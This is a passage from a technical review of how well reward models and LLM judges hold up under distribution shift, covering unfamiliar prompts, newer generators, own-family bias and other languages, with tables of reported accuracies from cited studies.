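Given one translated and one English pair, the energy score correctly distinguishes them 73% of the time when the summaries are translated, 63% when the texts are, and 77% when both are, compared with 50% by chance. At a threshold that correctly classifies 95% of one group, it misclassifies 60% of the other even in the easiest case, so it is too weak to filter out unreliable scores by itself. Adding $c$ to both reward scores changes the energy score $S$ by $-c$. The detector therefore depends on an offset that Bradley–Terry training leaves free,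 so it can work better for one reward model than for another with identical rankings.

### Does the reward model use the prompt at all?

Reward models may be robust to unfamiliar prompts because they largely ignore prompts. A fluent, well-organized summary often beats a clumsy one whatever the original text was about. LeVine and colleagues found that even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, argue that training on score gaps between chosen and rejected responses encourages models to ignore the prompt. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that depends on both the prompt and the response.

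Newer reward models' scores do depend strongly on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took responses from HelpSteer2, a collection of human-rated responses, and scored each one with its own prompt and with four random prompts from other responses. Scores were lower with the wrong prompts by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the reward model. Between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher with their own prompt than with all four wrong ones, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy would still be unchanged if both responses in a pair lost the same amount.

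In mathematics, they don't always lose the same amount. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had language models write several solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick the best. These reward models estimate whether a solution is correct, either as a whole (outcome) or step by step (process). The researchers altered what the reward model saw and recorded how often the chosen solution was right, averaged over four sets of problems:

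| What the reward model saw | Outcome model, Llama-3.1-8B, N = 8 | Process model, Llama-3.1-8B, N = 8 | Process model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% | 66.5% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% | 31.1% | 66.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% | 30.8% | 65.5% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% | 64.6% |
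| Question from a different problem | 24.0% | 23.2% | 65.4% |

The Llama-based reward models picked solutions from a weak generator, Llama-3.2-1B, so there was a lot to gain from selection. Without the question, they kept 71% and 77% of the gain, perhaps because a solution usually repeats the numbers it needs. With a question from a different problem, the results were slightly worse than with no selection. The wrong question must have changed how the eight solutions ranked rather than lowering all their scores equally, possibly because some incorrect solutions happened to fit it better.

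For these two models, a wrong prompt did far more harm than removing half the solution. The Qwen-based model instead lost the most when the end of the solution was missing, but its gain from selection was only 2.1 points to begin with. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent with itself and with the question.

Giving the reward model the wrong question is not a covariate shift, though, because none of the solutions answers that question and the researchers graded them against the original one. The experiment measures how much the ranking depends on the prompt, not accuracy on unfamiliar prompts that still match their responses.

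How much a reward model should rely on the prompt depends on the task. In the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), each of four responses has its own prompt, written to suit it. The best response therefore changes with the prompt, and a reward model that ignored the prompt would fail. On summary comparisons, a model that ignores the prompt can appear robust to unfamiliar prompts.

### Tests on newer reward models

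Nobody seems to have repeated the four-way comparison of translated texts and summaries on a larger, more recent reward model. In the closest follow-up, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2B both as a scalar-head reward model and as an implicit one through DPO. They tested prompt and response shifts in separate experiments.

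For the prompt shift, the reward models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The same group of people had labelled both sets. For the response shift, the models were trained on UltraFeedback and tested on its prompts with new responses from two versions of Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 labelled the new responses under the protocol used for the original data. The implicit reward model was less accurate than the scalar-head model under both shifts.

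The two experiments use different tasks, training data and labellers, so comparing them can't show which shift reduces accuracy more. The design also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prompt. A summary of a news article covers different events in different words from a summary of a Reddit post, so unfamiliar prompts also bring unfamiliar responses. In the notation for covariate shift, changing $P(x)$ also changes the overall distribution of responses, even if $P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$ stays fixed.

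LeVine and colleagues avoided this by pairing translated texts with the original English summaries, but few users would want that combination. Someone who asks in French for a summary of a French article expects a French summary. For that user, the relevant loss is the 7.9 points with both the text and the summary translated, rather than the 2.0 points with only the text translated.

The small loss of accuracy on unfamiliar prompts may also be specific to summaries. Singh and colleagues, whose judges had to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, found large losses on questions that were not in the training data.

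## How well do reward models rank responses from generators they have not seen?

New language models come out every few months, so a reward model soon has to rank responses from generators newer than its training data. Singh and colleagues designed their crossed comparison of weak and strong generators mainly to measure how much accuracy reward models lose when this happens. The study first appeared in September 2025 and became an ICLR conference paper in 2026.

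Nine open models fell into two groups when sorted by how often a single answer to a DeepScaleR mathematics problem was right. The four weak generators (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2-7B and Ministral-8B) got 17% to 26% of answers right. The five strong ones (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen-2.5-32B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B) got 42% to 50%. The models split into the same two groups on MMLU-Pro, where the weak ones got 35% to 43% right and the strong ones got 56% to 69%. Each training set used three generators from one group.

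The researchers trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, using three recipes. GPT-4o first wrote several evaluations of each training pair, which the researchers sorted by whether the verdict was right. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate the correct evaluations. DPO makes correct evaluations more likely relative to incorrect ones. The third recipe adds the two losses with equal weight. This gives nine judges per training set for DeepScaleR and six for MMLU-Pro, where the researchers left out Llama.

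### Four differences between four accuracies

Let $A_{t \to e}$ be the accuracy of a judge trained on responses from group $t$ and tested on responses from group $e$, where w is weak and s is strong. The study's main metrics are differences between these accuracies:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{FutureProof} &= A_{w \to s} - A_{w \to w}, & \text{RefreshAdvantage} &= A_{s \to s} - A_{w \to s},\\
\text{BackCompatibility} &= A_{s \to w} - A_{w \to w}, & \text{CompatibilityShift} &= A_{s \to w} - A_{s \to s}.
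\end{aligned}
$$

FutureProof is the change in accuracy when a judge trained on weak responses is tested on strong responses instead of weak ones. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on strong responses by training the judge on strong responses instead of weak ones. BackCompatibility compares the accuracy of these two judges on weak responses. CompatibilityShift is the change in accuracy when the judge trained on strong responses is tested on weak responses instead of strong ones.

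The table gives the results for DeepScaleR in percentage points, on questions that were not in the training data. The last column, which isn't from the study, is RefreshAdvantage minus BackCompatibility, divided by two. This is the average advantage of having the matching training data.

| Judge and recipe | FutureProof | Refresh-Advantage | Back-Compatibility | Compatibility-Shift | Cost of mismatch |
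|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −1.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 | 2.4 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 | −2.0 | 1.8 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | −2.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
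| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 | 4.4 |

Every judge trained on weak responses lost 0.9 to 6.2 points of accuracy on strong responses. Training on strong responses raised every judge's accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. With 2,500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

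The DeepScaleR results don't support the conclusion by Singh and colleagues that fresh data helps larger judges more. The paper attributes a 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but in its full list of accuracies, that gain is for Ministral-8B with both losses, which went from 53.3% to 60.9%. With DPO alone, Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points and Ministral-8B gained 4.3. With the other two recipes, the smaller judge gained more.

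### How much of the loss comes from mismatch?

The four accuracies of the Llama judge trained with DPO separate mismatch from difficulty:

| | Tested on weak responses | Tested on strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak responses | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| Trained on strong responses | 39.6% | 40.9% |

On strong responses, the judge trained on strong responses is 7.0 points more accurate than the judge trained on weak ones. On weak responses, it is still 0.2 points more accurate. Matching the training data to the test responses therefore improves accuracy by an average of 3.4 points ((7.0 − 0.2) / 2). Difficulty accounts for the other 2.1 points of the 5.5-point drop.

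The drop on strong responses averages 3.6 points across the nine judges, with 2.6 points due to mismatch and 1.0 to difficulty. Retraining on strong responses produces an average gain of 4.1 points. Mismatch again accounts for 2.6 points, and the other 1.5 arise because the strong responses were better training data for both tests.

Results from the untrained models suggest that difficulty plays a larger role. Before any judge training, the three models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong responses than on weak ones. Training on weak responses then raised average accuracy from 35.1% to 54.5% on weak responses and from 31.6% to 50.9% on strong ones, a gain of about 19 points on both. By this measure, what the judges learned from weak generators carried over almost completely. The crossed comparison is still the better estimate of mismatch, because the untrained judges' accuracy was close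 to the 25% expected from guessing and they may have failed for other reasons, such as always favouring the response shown first.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge more than long reasoning. Weak-trained judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong responses, and retraining on strong responses gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. By the same calculation as above, mismatch accounted for a loss of only 1.0 point on average. Most of the benefit of retraining there came from strong responses being better training data in general. Singh and colleagues recommend training on up-to-date responses. Both sets of results support that, because the strong-trained judges were at most 3.3 points behind the weak-trained ones on old responses and were sometimes ahead.

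Newer models far surpass these strong generators, the latest of which came out in March 2025. The losses are hard to extrapolate to current models. The strong generators had more than double the success rate of the weak ones on DeepScaleR, but a generator that solves nearly every problem would rarely produce the incorrect answer that each pair needs. Repeating the test today would therefore require harder questions, so both the questions and the generators would change.

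### Updating an old judge

Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, which means updating an existing judge instead of starting again. They trained the DPO judges, which had already been trained on weak responses, for one more pass, this time on strong responses.

| | Weak only | Weak, then strong | Strong only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, tested on strong | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
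| Ministral-8B, tested on strong | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B, tested on strong | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tested on weak | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Ministral-8B, tested on weak | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Mistral-24B, tested on weak | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

On strong responses, judges trained from scratch still beat the updated ones by 3.7 to 4.3 points. The paper concludes that this advantage largely disappears, citing values of 0.0 for Ministral-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B. But those values are the updated judge's gain over the old one, so the update achieved almost nothing.

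FutureProof moved closer to zero for all three judges. For Ministral-8B, it went from −1.6 to −0.4, but entirely because accuracy on weak responses fell, so the smaller drop between the two tests is not an advantage.

The updated judges trained on strong responses for about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for judges trained from scratch, so a longer update might close the gap. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that retraining in production raised accuracy on one new batch of chat comparisons from 62% to 74%, although new batches may also reflect new preferences.

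### Why were new questions so costly?

The largest drops in accuracy in the study came from new questions. The researchers compared accuracy on training-set questions paired with new responses to accuracy on questions the judge had not seen. On DeepScaleR, 17 of the 18 judges did worse on the new questions, by 2.1 to 10.2 points, and the other improved by 0.6 points. Mistral-24B, trained on strong responses with both losses, dropped the most, from 81.3% to 71.1%.

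This result doesn't necessarily contradict LeVine and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar responses reduce accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts, because the two studies use "unfamiliar" in different senses. LeVine and colleagues changed the kind of text by translating it. The new questions here come from the same collection as the training questions, so the distribution of prompts, $P(x)$, stays the same, and the only difference is that the judge wasn't trained on those particular questions.

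The new questions weren't harder, since the untrained models' accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points and by 0.3 on average. The loss is therefore better explained by the judges doing better on repeated questions. GPT-4o's evaluations discuss the problem at length, and a judge that remembers the right answer can check new responses against it. The largest judge generally had the biggest drops, which fits this explanation. The MMLU-Pro results fit it less well, because those judges made ten passes through their training data rather than three, yet lost only 1.2 to 4.5 points.

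The two kinds of novelty also cost about the same when we compare them in the same judges. These are the average accuracies of the nine weak-trained DeepScaleR judges:

| | Weak generators | Strong generators |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the training set | 59.1% | 53.9% |
| New questions | 54.5% | 50.9% |

Reward model accuracy falls by 5.2 points with strong generators alone, 4.6 points with new questions alone, and 8.2 points with both. Difficulty accounts for part of the drop with strong generators but very little of the drop with new questions. In this experiment, the drop due to distribution mismatch is therefore larger for new questions.

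The experiment doesn't overturn the 2023 result, because its new prompts are not a distribution shift and the change in responses is milder than translating English summaries into French. It does show that a test set that reuses training prompts overstates how well a reward model will do on new prompts, even if all the responses are new.

### Holding out a whole family

The weak and strong generators in this experiment come from the same families. A judge trained on responses from Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3.1 is tested on responses from Gemma-3, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.3. Responses from a new family might be harder to judge, because the judge couldn't rely on patterns that successive versions share.

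In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested this with a different kind of model, Precog-RM, which predicts whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as handling a customer's request using software tools. A frozen text encoder converts every action and reply from the environment into a vector, and a small network condenses the sequence into a single point. For each new task, the system receives four successful and four failed attempts by the agent under test. It scores further attempts by how much closer their points are to the average success than to the average failure.

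The agents ran on models from three families: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini. The researchers measured AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Within a single task, this equals ranking accuracy over all pairs of a success and a failure. All the test tasks were new, and the results are averages over three collections of tasks:

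| Attempts used in training | Tested on DeepSeek | Tested on Qwen | Tested on GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek only | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.763 |
| Qwen only | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.826 |
| GPT only | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.861 |
| The two other families | 0.801 | 0.868 | 0.837 |
| All three | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.863 |

Reward models trained on one family had an average AUROC of 0.858 on that family and 0.795 on the other two. Each family appears equally often as training and as test data in both averages, so differences in difficulty or training data quality cannot explain the 6-point gap. Adding a second family to the training data raised AUROC on the third to 0.835, which closed more than half of the gap.

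The baseline for these comparisons is about 0.77, the score of the same network with random weights. It is higher than 0.5 because the eight labelled attempts already provide a lot of information. Relative to this baseline, training on one other family added only 2 points on an unseen family, and training on two added 6.

Some of the improvement may come from training on more tasks. Gill and colleagues attribute all of it to the variety of models, on the grounds that a further model adds no new tasks, but they trained only on tasks where a model had succeeded at least eight times and failed at least eight times. In BFCLv3, a set of tasks that involve calling software functions, 36 tasks met this condition for GPT-5-mini and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so adding DeepSeek's attempts to GPT's brought in at least 57 more tasks.

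Training on more collections of tasks didn't help with unseen ones. On AgentClinic, which simulates medical consultations, AUROC was about 0.62 whether the training data came from one other collection or two, lower than the 0.68 for untrained, random weights. Training on a different family of models, however, was still useful.

AgentClinic also suggests why stronger generators could be easier to rank. The researchers stopped each consultation just before the final diagnosis and had the same model write that diagnosis ten more times. For the three original models, all ten diagnoses received the same grade in only 40% to 61% of consultations. In the rest, success depended partly on chance, so the highest AUROC that any predictor based on the consultation could reach was 0.89 to 0.95, depending on the model. For the newer GPT-5.6-Terra, all ten grades matched in 95% of consultations, and the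 limit was 0.99.

Other methods of checking a model's work also work on unseen generators, though less predictably. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes short programs that check outputs, developed on responses from GPT-4.1. These programs often worked well on other models' responses, but in a few cases they gave no improvement or made results slightly worse. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a small verifier for agents in simulated environments raised the success rate of Qwen-2.5-VL-72B from 30% to 38%, although the verifier's training hadn't involved that model.

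### Do reward models favour their own family?

A reward model might prefer responses from generators in the same family as the language model it was trained from. Singh and colleagues avoided this by excluding that family from the generators. Their design would have hidden most of the effect anyway, because any fixed bonus the reward model gives a generator cancels out when both responses in a pair come from that generator.

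Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favor responses from their own model family, using responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked the eight responses by each reward model's score, then compared the rankings across groups of reward models. Because every group ranked the same responses, differences in response quality can't explain differences between the groups. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a family of open models derived from Llama) each ranked responses from their own family slightly higher than the other groups did.

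The preference persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. It was stronger for Tulu responses when the training data included responses from Tulu, so both the starting model and the preference pairs contribute to it.

A small preference of this kind can barely change overall accuracy. Suppose that the true gap between two responses is 1 and the reward model's estimate of that gap has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives an accuracy of 75%. If the model adds a bonus of 0.3 to responses from its own family, and each is paired with a response from another family, accuracy rises to $\Phi(1.3/1.5)$, or 81%, when the family's response is better and falls to $\Phi(0.7/1.5)$, or 68%, when it is worse. If both cases are equally common, the average is 74%. A benchmark with a balanced mix of generators would therefore show hardly any loss, even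 though the same bonus could badly skew a comparison between two particular generators.

Some evidence suggests that mixing responses from different generators has little effect on benchmark scores. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality questions for RewardBench 2, they compared versions that took all four responses from one generator with versions that mixed responses from several. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions had a correlation above 0.85.

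Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured sensitivity to style more directly. For each response, they calculated how probable its text was under a given language model $m$, compared with nine others:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x),$$

where $s$ is the log probability per byte of text. A high value means that the response is more typical of model $m$ than of the others. They then correlated this value with the scores of five reward models on 4,800 responses. The average strength of the correlation was about 0.1, but for particular language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, in either direction. Squaring these figures suggests that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in score ranks on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

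These percentages are probably upper estimates of the bias, because Fein and colleagues didn't hold answer quality constant. If one model writes better answers than the others, a good reward model should give higher scores to text that resembles that model's answers. The researchers acknowledge that style is hard to separate from content, and they doubt that a simple correction would remove the bias.

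Part of the preference may come from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares the implicit rewards of Llama and Gemma models for one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Relative to each other, the Llama model most favored "Freedom" and the Gemma models "Love". Reward models built on the two families could therefore differ in this way before any preference training.

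Researchers have studied family preference more often in judges than in reward models. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), earlier experiments found that judges favoured related models by 3 to 12 points. The paper's reanalysis of another dataset detected no additional preference for a judge's own model, but the data covered only one pair of companies and couldn't rule out an effect of that size. Some apparent favouritism is justified. On questions with checkable answers, strong judges often prefer their own responses because those responses are right.

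*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both to write responses and to judge them. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, the researchers found that judges were modestly more lenient towards responses from their own model family. The adjustment didn't change the models' ranking.

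## Does accuracy carry over to other languages?

LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment used one small reward model and three languages closely related to English. A year later, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (*M-RewardBench*, 2024) tested 23 models on a much wider range of languages. They used Google Translate to translate the RewardBench pairs into 23 languages, counting Chinese once for each of its two scripts. They removed prompts that make sense only in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon", and coding tasks that translation software handles badly. This left 2,869 pairs per language.

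Judges were about 3 points less accurate on average in other languages than in English, while scalar-head and implicit reward models were more than 8 points less accurate. The largest drops were 6 points for a judge and more than 13 for the other two types. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, stayed between 82% and 85% in every language. The scalar-head model Tülu 2.5 13B ranged from 56% in Hindi to 75% in Portuguese.

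Most of this difference comes from the Chat pairs, which cover ordinary conversation. On these pairs, the seven judges among the ten best models lost an average of 1.7 points, while the other three models lost 17. On the more difficult Chat-Hard pairs, the judges lost slightly more than the others, 6 points compared with 5.

Gureja and colleagues report that reward models do better in languages with more available text. The writing system seems to matter too. Averaged over all 23 models, accuracy is about 64% in Persian and 65% in Hindi, but 69% in Indonesian and Romanian, which have less text available and use the Latin alphabet. Portuguese comes first with 70%. (The paper's text names Arabic as the lowest, at 62.8%, but its full results put Arabic at 66%.)

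### How much of the drop comes from translation?

A reward model can score lower in Hindi because it is bad at Hindi, because translation damaged the pair, or because Hindi speakers prefer the other response. *M-RewardBench* largely rules out the last cause by design. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish labelled a sample of the translated pairs and at first agreed with the English labels 80% to 87% of the time. Most disagreements were over unsafe requests, where the annotators preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers discussed these cases with them and settled the labels according to what the benchmark is meant to test. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98%, partly because of these discussions.

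Even a few reversed labels could explain the judges' drop in accuracy. If translation reversed 5% of the labels at random, a judge that is right 90% of the time would have a measured accuracy of 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). That 4-point drop is larger than the judges' average drop. Reversed labels can't explain why the other reward models lost 5 points more than the judges, because both groups ranked the same translated pairs. The other reward models must be weaker in other languages or more sensitive to clumsy translations.

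Accuracy fell by another 1 to 3 points when the researchers switched from Google Translate to NLLB, a weaker open translation system. They didn't test human translations.

A second translation of RewardBench gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, made their own versions in four languages and tested GPT-4o on them. Its accuracy was lower than on *M-RewardBench* in all four:

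| GPT-4o's accuracy | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M-RewardBench* | 81.9% | 81.3% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Hong and colleagues | 80.4% | 78.6% | 75.2% | 72.1% |

The two teams may also have used different prompts and different versions of GPT-4o, and *M-RewardBench* leaves out the pairs that translate worst. Still, a 7.7-point difference in Chinese is more than twice the average loss that *M-RewardBench* reports for judges. A single translated benchmark therefore gives only a rough estimate of how well a judge works in a language.

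Translation can also make a response more attractive to a judge. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges to choose between a text written by a person and a version of it that software had translated into another language and back. They presented each pair in both orders and counted only consistent verdicts. GPT-4o often preferred the machine-translated version in languages with little available text, but rarely in languages with a lot. Much of this preference should cancel when both responses come from the same translation software, but it can distort the ranking when only one of them is a translation.

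### Training in one language, ranking in another

Few languages have large collections of human preferences, so developers would like to train a reward model on English pairs and use it in other languages. This can work because the underlying language model learned many languages in pretraining and often represents sentences with the same meaning in similar ways. A scalar-head reward model computes $r = w \cdot h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is the internal representation of prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $w$ contains the weights of the added layer. Suppose that translating a pair into Spanish moves both representations by the same vector $d$. Both scores then change by $w \cdot d$, so the ranking stays the same, even if the reward model wasn't trained on any Spanish preference pairs.

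Hong and colleagues tested this with 86,000 English preference pairs, which they machine-translated into the four languages. For each language, they trained one reward model on the English pairs and one on the translated pairs, and tested both on the translated benchmark:

| Tested on | Llama-3.2-3B, trained on translations | Llama-3.2-3B, trained on English | Qwen2.5-3B, trained on translations | Qwen2.5-3B, trained on English |
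|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

Models trained on English data scored higher than models trained on translations in all eight comparisons, by 4.0 points on average. Most of this advantage comes from the reasoning category, which includes a lot of program code. Without that category, the average advantage is 1.5 points, and in Chinese the models trained on translations score higher. On Chinese chat, their lead is 14 points with Llama and 11 with Qwen.

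The researchers think this happens because English training does the least damage to what the language model learned in pretraining. They fed each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how similar its internal representations were across languages. After English training, the similarity stayed close to that in the original model. Korean training pushed the five languages closest together, which suggests that it had erased distinctions between them. A simpler explanation is that machine translation made the training data worse. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no preference pairs that native speakers wrote and labelled.

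In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and used each one to improve a model's summaries in the other five languages. They did the same with conversations in English, Spanish and Russian. In the best case, people preferred the improved model's answers to the original model's more than 70% of the time. Sometimes a reward model trained in another language worked better than one trained in the target language.

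Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up quirks of its own language, such as giving higher scores to particular words, and that a policy writing in another language can't exploit them. The evidence for this is thin. A formula that only counted words explained 65% of the variation in the reward models' scores in their own language and 63% in other languages.

Neither study shows that a reward model is equally accurate in every language. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, reward models often ranked or classified responses in other languages only slightly better than simple baselines, although people don't agree much on these ratings either. Accuracy also barely predicted which source language would produce the best policy. ArmoRM, a strong English reward model that Hong and colleagues tested, fell from 90.4% in English to 69.6% in Chinese, losing about half of its margin over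 chance, though their Chinese translation probably accounts for some of the drop. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports accuracies of only 57% to 68% for English-trained models on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations of Reddit comparisons from SHP, a dataset in which Pan and colleagues' tool flagged almost half of the labels.

### The ranking can survive while the scores move

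The offset $w \cdot d$ shifts the scores without changing the ranking. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, measured this effect with four judges and four scalar-head reward models on *M-RewardBench*. Most of these models gave the same content higher scores in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic than in English, French or Italian. Developers who accept every response above a fixed score would therefore apply a laxer standard in some languages. One reward model correctly ranked 93% of safety pairs in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but at the same threshold it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

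Zhou and colleagues link the higher scores to uncertainty, because models tended to give higher scores to text that was harder for them to predict. Scores still differed by language after they adjusted for this. Translation is another possible cause. Only the English text is original, and the non-English pairs came from Google Translate, although the paper describes them as the work of professional translators. Judges favor machine-translated text, most strongly in languages with little text, and this could produce the same pattern.

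In *MM-Eval*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) found that models gave good responses lower scores and bad responses higher scores in languages with little available text than in other languages. This narrows the gap between good and bad responses, so smaller errors are enough to reverse their order.

A judge can be equally accurate in two languages and still reach different verdicts on the same pairs. If it is right on 80% of pairs in both English and Indonesian, its verdicts could differ on as many as 40% of them. According to *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges are often inconsistent on the same content in different languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training made them more consistent.

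### Newer benchmarks and native speakers' preferences

The gap between English and translated pairs has narrowed since 2024, at least for judges. For *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. Zhang and colleagues trained DIBJudge on the same examples and also trained it to ignore signs of machine translation. The table compares these judges with others from 2025. R3 is an earlier judge trained only on English, and IndoPref is a collection of Indonesian preferences.

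| Judge | RewardBench (English) | *M-RewardBench* | *MM-Eval* | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no judge training | 89.7% | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| R3, from Qwen3-14B | 91.0% | 88.1% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| mR3, from Qwen3-14B | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% | 85.0% | 72.2% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6% | 89.0% | 76.3% | 68.4% |
| DIBJudge, from Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 91.4% | 87.5% | – |

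The models in the first three rows were trained from the same starting model. English-only training raised accuracy by 1.3 points in English and lowered it slightly in other languages, while multilingual training raised it in both. DIBJudge scored only 0.4 points higher on the translated pairs than on the English ones, and *M-RewardBench* leaves out some of the English pairs.

*MM-Eval* covers 18 languages, including Swahili and Basque, without translating whole preference pairs. Its tasks include mathematics with checkable answers and conversations that people ranked. The 12 models tested in 2024 averaged 68.9%. Nemotron-Multilingual-49B and mR3 score within 0.2 points of each other on *M-RewardBench*, which uses translated pairs, but 10 points apart on *MM-Eval*. Son and colleagues found that *MM-Eval* scores predicted which models were best at selecting answers in best-of-N, whereas scores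 on English and machine-translated benchmarks did not.

*IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 models on 4,099 pairs. Native speakers of Indonesian wrote the 522 prompts and rated the responses, which came from five language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 74.3%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar-head model with 8 billion parameters, scored 71.7%, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4.1, so outside English, scalar-head models aren't necessarily less accurate than judges.

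In the table, mR3 scores 15 points lower on IndoPref than on *M-RewardBench*, but this gap can't be attributed to language alone. The two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, responses and labelling, and IndoPref has no English version labelled by English speakers to compare with. Even within Indonesian, Gemini's accuracy ranged from 58% on translation tasks to 83% on text analysis.

The language of the instructions can also affect accuracy. When Wiyono and colleagues translated the judging instructions into Indonesian, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 63.5%, while Gemini's fell by less than half a percentage point. The pairs and labels were the same, so Indonesian preferences can't explain GPT-4.1's drop.

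Some newer collections focus on qualities that translated pairs can't test well. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,423 human-labelled pairs in 47 language varieties to measure whether responses read as if a native speaker had written them. Judges trained on this data improved substantially, but their ratings still differed from people's. *Cheems* (2025) describes a Chinese benchmark with human labels and 1,346 prompts from real users. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) covers the knowledge, values and safety norms of ten cultures, where the better answer may depend on who is asking.

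The good results on *M-RewardBench* also may not carry over to languages with very little text. *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that none of the *M-RewardBench* languages counts as low-resource, and introduces a benchmark for judges of images and text that adds Bengali and Kazakh. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews an evaluation in which a judge's agreement with people on paired responses averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

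## How far do rewording, formatting and style change the ranking?

Changes much smaller than translation can also reverse a ranking. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They tested ten leading reward models, including three judges. Some changes follow a fixed template, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, or have Llama-3-70B paraphrase the prompt and both responses. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. Unlike LeVine and colleagues' random word edits, most of these changes keep the text readable.

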